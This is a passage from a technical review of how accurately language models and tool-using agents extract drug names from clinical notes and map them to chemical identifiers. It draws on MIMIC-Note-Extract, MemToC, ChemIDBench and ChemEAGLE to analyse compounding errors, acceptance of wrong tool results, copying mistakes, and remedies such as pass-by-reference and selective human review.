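### Finding the drugs in whole notes

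The Ontario entries and the strings in the RxMap and Llettuce tests each describe a medicine that someone has already separated from the surrounding text. With a hospital note, a program must first find the drug names in the text.

*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and simple rules to turn 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables. The rules split each summary into sections, and a model then listed the medicines in the two medication sections with their doses, routes and frequencies. Three doctors checked the results against the original text for 171 cases per section.

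| Measure | Medicines on admission | Medicines at discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Entries correct | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| Whole lists correct | 95.4% | 84.8% |

About one discharge list in seven had at least one mistake, because small error rates add up over a long list. The most common mistake was leaving something out. In one case, the model omitted insulin that the summary clearly listed. In another, it turned a single dose of the diuretic furosemide into a daily prescription.

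The scores exclude entries that the doctors marked as ambiguous, which made up 19% of judgments for admission and 24% for discharge. Excluding them probably doesn't hide many errors. Most of the disagreement came from one doctor who marked entries as ambiguous when the summary gave no strength, even though the doctors agreed that the model had extracted everything in the text.

These percentages measure how accurately the models copied the lists, not how accurately the drugs on them could be coded. A copied brand name counts as correct even if the model can't identify the ingredients. The task was also easier than searching a whole note, because the medicines had their own sections. The researchers left the account of the hospital stay as plain text, so the test doesn't cover drugs that appear only there.

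Schwethelm and colleagues mapped the medicine names to RxNorm ingredients when they compared the admission lists with separate lists from the emergency department. Before the mapping, 44.7% of the extracted medicines matched a name on the emergency list, and afterwards 74.3% did. The additional matches, almost 30% of the entries, were medicines that the two lists had named differently, such as "Tylenol" and "acetaminophen". The remaining 25.7% can't be read as an error rate, because staff may have compiled the two lists at different times or left different medicines out.

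RxMap's developers suggest connecting it to a program that extracts medicines from notes. As a rough guide, if the program extracted 97.2% of discharge medicines correctly and RxMap coded 96.4% of those correctly, about 94% would be both extracted and coded correctly. The true figure could be higher, because some extraction errors affect only the dose, or lower, because neither test covers drugs that appear only in the narrative.

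## Errors that remain after tools are added

The 94% estimate for hospital notes came from multiplying the accuracies of two steps. The same calculation can include every step of a tool-aided lookup, where several small error rates can add up to a large one.

### Accuracy step by step

A mapping with a lookup tool has five steps:

1. The model decides whether to call the tool.
2. It writes the query.
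3. The tool returns one or more records, or nothing.
4. The model, or a program, chooses a record.
5. The model carries the identifier into its answer or the next tool call.

Suppose the model calls the tool for a share c of the names and answers the rest from memory with accuracy m. Let q, t, s and f be the accuracies of steps 2 to 5. If errors at different steps are independent, the overall accuracy is

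A = c × (q × t × s × f) + (1 − c) × m

The following figures are invented to illustrate the formula. The model always calls the tool and writes a good query for 99% of names. The tool's results include the right record 98% of the time, the model chooses correctly 95% of the time, and it copies the identifier correctly 98% of the time. Overall accuracy is then

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.903

Suppose the model skips the tool for one name in ten and gets 44% of those right from memory. Overall accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.903 + 0.1 × 0.44, or about 0.857. The 44% is realistic for some models, since it is close to GPT-5's unaided score on systematic names and within the range Hu and colleagues found for common names.

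The table shows how much the total would improve if the system's designers fixed different steps.

| Illustrative system | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| One name in ten skips the tool | 85.7% |
| Every name goes to the tool | 90.3% |
| Every name goes to the tool, and copying is perfect | 92.2% |
| Every name goes to the tool, and the model chooses correctly 99% of the time | 94.1% |

With these figures, sending every name to the tool gains more than perfect copying does. The ranking would differ in a system such as ChemToolAgent, where nearly all the errors on specialised tasks came from the tools. Nobody seems to have measured all five steps on one set of names.

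The assumption of independence matters little when every step is fairly accurate. The four error rates in the example are 1%, 2%, 5% and 2%. If no name failed at more than one step, the errors would total 10% and accuracy would be 90%. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, accuracy would be 95%, the accuracy of the weakest step. Obscure names are probably harder at several steps, so the true accuracy should be a little above the 90.3% calculated by assuming independence.

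Longer lists are more likely to contain an error. At 90.3% accuracy per name, a list of ten names has about a 36% chance of being entirely correct.

The formula also assumes that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. But a search that tolerates misspellings can sometimes find the right record from a misspelled query. A model could also detect and reject a wrong record, though the available tests suggest that this is rare.

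### Wrong records that models accept

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models keep a correct answer when a tool contradicts it. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 542 factual questions about topics such as people, places and dates. Each model answered first from memory, then again with a tool result that the researchers had made right or wrong.

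The four instruction-tuned models kept a correct answer only 6.5% to 17.1% of the time when the tool gave a wrong one. They adopted the tool's correct answer 86.0% to 93.1% of the time when their own was wrong.

Accepting the tool's answer is usually sensible for chemical names, because OPSIN is far more accurate than any model's memory. But a model that nearly always accepts the tool's answer will rarely catch its errors. A disagreement between the model and the tool also doesn't show which one is wrong. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists wrong queries and misread output among the causes of such disagreements, so the database may have returned the correct result for the name it received.

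ChemIDBench, the October 2026 benchmark by Saadi and Wang, tests a similar conflict with drugs. The researchers gave models the SMILES string of one drug and told them it was "known as" a second drug with a different medical use. They then asked, in separate questions, what the molecule's common name is, what it treats, and whether it contains a benzene ring.

| Model | Repeated the wrong name | Gave the structure's real name | Gave a correct use for the named drug | Right about the structure's benzene ring |
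|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.8% | 0.0% | 37.3% | 89.3% |
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | 85.5% | 1.0% | 32.3% | 95.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 77.8% | 0.0% | 43.2% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 0.0% | 32.1% | 75.9% |

The results in the first two columns are less serious than they look, because the prompt supplied the wrong name and these models can rarely name a drug from its SMILES string anyway. The other two columns are more worrying. Qwen2-72B gave a correct use for the named drug almost as often as when given the name alone (44.1%), and it was right about the structure's benzene ring almost as often as when given the SMILES string alone (84.3%). An agent that used both answers could report the medical use of one drug and the structure of another as belonging to a single substance.

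Saadi and Wang also asked five models whether a name matched a structure. Some of the wrong names in the test belonged to drugs with similar structures, and others to drugs at least twice as large or at most half as large.

| Model | Rejected similar wrong names | Rejected very different wrong names | Failed to accept right names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v1.5-8B | 43.1% | 62.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.6% | 59.7% | 23.5% |
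| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | 36.9% | 84.3% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2-72B | 22.2% | 47.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.5% | 28.5% | 12.7% |

ChemDFM-v1.5 rejected more of the similar wrong names than any other model, but only because it rejected so many names of every kind. ChemDFM-v2.0 was the best at telling right names from wrong ones, but it would still be a poor checker of a tool's output. If a tool returned 1,000 records, 50 of them for a similar but wrong drug, the model would catch about 18 of the 50 and also flag about 61 correct records. A real tool's mistakes may be even harder to catch, because they often involve another salt or stereoisomer of the right drug.

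ChemIDBench covers only open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and there seems to be no published test of this kind on larger models or the leading commercial ones. Those models would probably do better, since GPT-5 reads SMILES strings well, but it is unknown by how much. Size alone didn't help within ChemIDBench, where the 72-billion-parameter model rejected fewer wrong but similar names than either chemistry model.

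Names can mislead a model, but they can also improve its accuracy. When Saadi and Wang added the correct common name to the SMILES string, Qwen2-72B's accuracy in identifying what drugs treat rose from 0.8% to 42.5%. A lookup tool should therefore return the name along with the structure. The program should keep the two together, because a model is unlikely to detect that they come from different records.

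### Copying the tool's answer

Even after a tool returns the right structure, the model can change it. Chen and colleagues measured this in the November 2026 version of their ChemEAGLE paper. The task was to read the diagrams and tables in which chemists publish reactions and write every molecule as SMILES. The test set had 424 of these graphics, containing 3,613 reactions.

Two general-purpose coding agents, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 5 and Codex running on GPT-5.6-sol, scored lower than ChemEAGLE even though they had its chemistry tools, instructions for using them and three worked examples. A reaction counted as correct only if every reactant, product and drawn catalyst or reagent was exactly right. Claude Code had an F1 score of 47.7% and Codex 37.1%, while ChemEAGLE scored 80.2% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 77.8% with GPT-5.6-sol.

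To find the source of the agents' errors, the researchers replayed all the tool calls. They classed a molecule as copied if it matched a structure a tool had returned, and as written otherwise. "Written" therefore includes structures an agent took from a tool and then edited.

| Agent and type of molecule | Copied from a tool | Correct when copied | Correct when written | Share of wrong molecules that the agent wrote |
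|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, products | 58.5% | 95.8% | 85.3% | 71.2% |
| Claude Code, reactants | 46.3% | 97.7% | 93.4% | 76.9% |
| Claude Code, catalysts and reagents | 76.1% | 84.8% | 75.4% | 33.7% |
| Codex, products | 51.6% | 93.8% | 82.3% | 72.7% |
| Codex, reactants | 39.7% | 96.7% | 91.5% | 79.5% |
| Codex, catalysts and reagents | 72.3% | 83.4% | 73.3% | 38.1% |

The paper's headline figure is that the agents wrote 71% to 79% of their wrong structures themselves rather than copying them, but this covers only products and reactants. Across all molecules, the share was 50.6% for Claude Code and 55.2% for Codex. Products and reactants that the agents wrote were about three times as likely to be wrong as those they copied.

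Part of that difference may be due to the molecules. An agent has more reason to write a structure itself when the tools have failed on it, so the molecules whose structures it wrote were probably harder on average.

Rewriting also doesn't explain the whole gap between the agents and ChemEAGLE. The researchers counted a molecule as correct if it matched any molecule in the same graphic, even one from another reaction. For one graphic, Claude Code repeated the general template six times instead of giving the six specific starting materials. The template is in the answer key, so each copy would count as a correct molecule even though all six reactions were wrong.

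ChemEAGLE avoids most rewriting by numbering the molecules that its tools find. The model refers to molecules by number and describes any correction, such as changing a misread atom label, and a program checks and applies the change. With three models, 97% to 98% of ChemEAGLE's products and reactants were copied from tool output. Of these copies, 91% to 98% were correct, compared with 70% to 82% of the structures that the models wrote themselves.

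Those percentages imply that the model itself introduced errors into less than 1% of ChemEAGLE's products and reactants. At least 2% were wrong structures that it copied from tool output. Once a system copies reliably, most of its remaining errors come from the tools or from how the model uses them.

The agents' error rates don't apply directly to looking up names. A reaction graphic often gives one general structure and a list of groups to attach to it, so it made sense for the agents to edit what the tools returned. A name lookup usually returns a finished string, which the model only has to repeat. In the test by Ahn and colleagues, the model reported all 48 codes without changing them. Still, a model can change a structure whenever it retypes one, and that risk applies to name lookups too.

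Models may be especially likely to miscopy long, repetitive strings. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could reproduce strings with many repeated sections. All the models often failed, and their accuracy on longer inputs often fell well below 50%. However, *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models copy random letters almost perfectly.

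Both papers suggest the same explanation. A model seems to copy by finding where the text it has just written appears in the original and continuing from there. When the same sequence occurs many times, it can continue from the wrong occurrence.

Some chemicals have repetitive structures too. The SMILES string for the pollutant PFOA, OC(=O)C(F)(F)C(F)(F)C(F)(F)C(F)(F)C(F)(F)C(F)(F)C(F)(F)F, repeats C(F)(F) seven times in a row. Leaving out one repeat gives PFHpA, a related pollutant with one carbon fewer. Neither paper tested SMILES strings, and most of the test strings were much longer than this one, so models may well copy PFOA reliably. Lipids, polymers and large peptides have longer repeats, and models are more likely to miscopy them.

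### Comparing the remedies

Each of the main remedies works on a different kind of error.

| Remedy | Errors it can prevent or catch | Errors it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing identifiers by reference | copying mistakes | wrong records and wrong choices | changes to every tool |
| Checking a second source | mistakes in only one source | mistakes that both sources share | disagreements to settle |
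| Returning no match | forced guesses | wrong records that look right | more blanks |
| Sending doubtful cases to a person | errors with low confidence scores | errors with high scores | staff time and labelled examples |

*Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) distinguishes two ways to give a model data. Pass-by-copy puts the data in the prompt as text, while pass-by-reference keeps it in the program and lets the model inspect the parts it needs. In a chemistry agent, the lookup tool could save paracetamol's SMILES string as "compound 1" and give the model only the name and label. The model would then send "compound 1" to the safety checker, and the program would insert the SMILES string, so the model could not turn paracetamol into metacetamol by misplacing a letter.

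Nobody seems to have tested separately how much perfect copying improves name lookup. ChemEAGLE's lead of 33 to 41 points over the agents does not measure this, because ChemEAGLE also divides the work differently and runs more checks. In the illustrative example, perfect copying adds only about two points.

References can also introduce errors, because a model can pick the wrong label. ChemEAGLE normally draws each molecule's number on the graphic. When Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 3.7 Flash the numbers and positions as text instead, the share of molecules taken from the wrong reaction rose from 1.8% to 3.4%. F1 fell from 82.2% to 79.0%, and by 7 to 8 points with two weaker models. Labels for chemical names should therefore include the name, so that the model doesn't have to match a number to a compound.

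Hiding too much of a tool's output can also cause errors. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) studied agents that ran a water-chemistry simulator with very long reports. It found that when agents had to open the report through a table of contents, they calculated the right value about as often but gave it as their answer less often. A name record is short enough that the name, formula and label can stay in the agent's view.

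A simpler safeguard is to let the model copy the structure and have a program compare it with the tool's output. ChemEAGLE does this in its last step, where the model writes the final record as text and a program flags any product or reactant that doesn't match a structure from the tools. The check needs no change to the tools, but it also flags structures that the model corrected on purpose.

**Checking a second source.** Suppose two databases are each right for 95% of names and make independent errors. Both would be wrong for only 0.25% of names, so accepting a record only when they agree would let through at most 2 or 3 wrong records per 1,000, compared with 50 from one database alone. But they would disagree on nearly 100 names per 1,000, and the first database would be right for about half of those.

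Comparing two databases catches far fewer errors if their errors are not independent. If half of each database's errors came from the same old mistake, at least 25 wrong records per 1,000 would get through. Databases copy from one another, so two matching records may come from a single source. Converting a PubChem record's systematic name back to a structure with OPSIN is not an independent check either, because software generated that name from the record's structure. The two will agree even if the record is for the wrong drug.

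A better comparison uses information from outside the lookup, such as a CAS number on the bottle. Molecular weight can also help, as in ChemCost, but it can't distinguish isomers. This is a serious gap, because isomer errors were the most common kind in the analysis tasks of *Crucible* (2026), which tested 14 models as chemistry agents. In these errors, the model gave the right formula but the wrong isomer. Those tasks didn't involve looking up names, but if a lookup returned the record for an isomer of the intended compound, that record would also pass a molecular weight check.

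Review by a language model can help when the model has the original source. ChemEAGLE uses the same underlying model to review its plan and each agent's output against the graphic. Switching off both reviews lowered F1 from 82.2% to 77.1%. About 90% of the problems flagged in the agents' output were real, and the final answer fixed 70% of those. The review still missed an agent's error in 12% of the graphics. A model that checks a drug name against a SMILES string has no graphic, so it must rely on its own knowledge, which was the weak point in ChemIDBench.

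When a tool finds no match, it can return an explicit error instead of the closest match, but this helps only if the model then leaves the answer blank. In *MemToC*, the four instruction-trained models declined to answer after a tool error 73.9% to 99.5% of the time. Mistral 7B had the lowest rate, answering anyway about a quarter of the time. A program can keep the answer blank by rejecting any identifier that didn't come from a tool.

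Training a model to resist wrong tool results can also make it less likely to follow correct ones or to decline to answer after a tool error. After Varlamov and colleagues trained Mistral on examples of right and wrong results, it kept its correct answers 53.4% of the time when the tool was wrong, up from 10.9%. But it followed correct tools 57.9% of the time, down from 86.0%, and declined to answer after a tool error 16.2% of the time, down from 73.9%. The side effects were smaller in the other models, but 19 of the 20 combinations of model and method the researchers tried made models less likely to decline when they should.

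Whether a blank is better than a guess depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On the 41 difficult reagent names from ChemEAGLE's audit, using Gemini 3.7 Flash would give 7 wrong structures and leave 3 names blank, compared with 41 blanks without the model. If a wrong structure does w times as much harm as a blank, using the model does less harm overall when 3 + 7w is less than 41, or when w is below about 5.4. A chemist compiling a searchable database might accept those errors, but a hospital probably shouldn't, since a wrong but real drug code can do far more harm than a blank.

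Sending doubtful cases to a person is the remedy that has been measured most directly, although again on reaction graphics. For each reaction, ChemEAGLE estimates the probability that everything in it is correct. It combines a language model's answers to fixed questions about the graphic with facts that a program can check, such as whether each structure came from a tool and whether any stereochemistry is missing. Chen and colleagues trained the scoring program on reactions they had already marked right or wrong, and tested it on graphics not used in training.

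The scores were well calibrated. Their predicted accuracy differed from actual accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for the language model's self-reported confidence. Reviewing the 20% of reactions with the lowest scores would find 68% of the errors, while reviewing a random 20% would find about 20%.

Four chemists then tried different levels of review. In selective review, they checked only reactions that scored below 0.85, which made up 35% of the output.

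| Method | Time per graphic | Accuracy | Cost per graphic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemEAGLE without review | 1.5 minutes | 81.7% | $0.11 |
| Selective review | 4.1 minutes | 96.6% | $2.16 |
| Review of every reaction | 10.5 minutes | 99.4% | $5.36 |
| Extraction by hand | 34.3 minutes | 98.4% | $17.16 |

At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, selective review added about 15 points of accuracy for roughly $2 per graphic, and reviewing the rest added another 3 points for about $3. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the four chemists who did the reviews had helped create the answer key and had already reviewed all the graphics once before the selective review. New reviewers would likely be slower and miss more.

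The scores were least effective at catching misread structures, which usually look like ordinary molecules. They flagged 86% of the reactions with this error, compared with 99% of those in which a group was still undefined. This kind of error matters most for names, since a wrong record from a name lookup also looks like an ordinary molecule. The record would also pass the check on where the structure came from, because it came from a tool.

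A similar score for drug names could use other signals, such as whether two sources agree, how closely the text matches the record, and whether the record is for a salt. RxMap's confidence labels use agreement between the model and the lookup, but they aren't probabilities. To set a sensible threshold for review, a hospital would have to check a sample of its own mappings by hand, including some with high-confidence labels.
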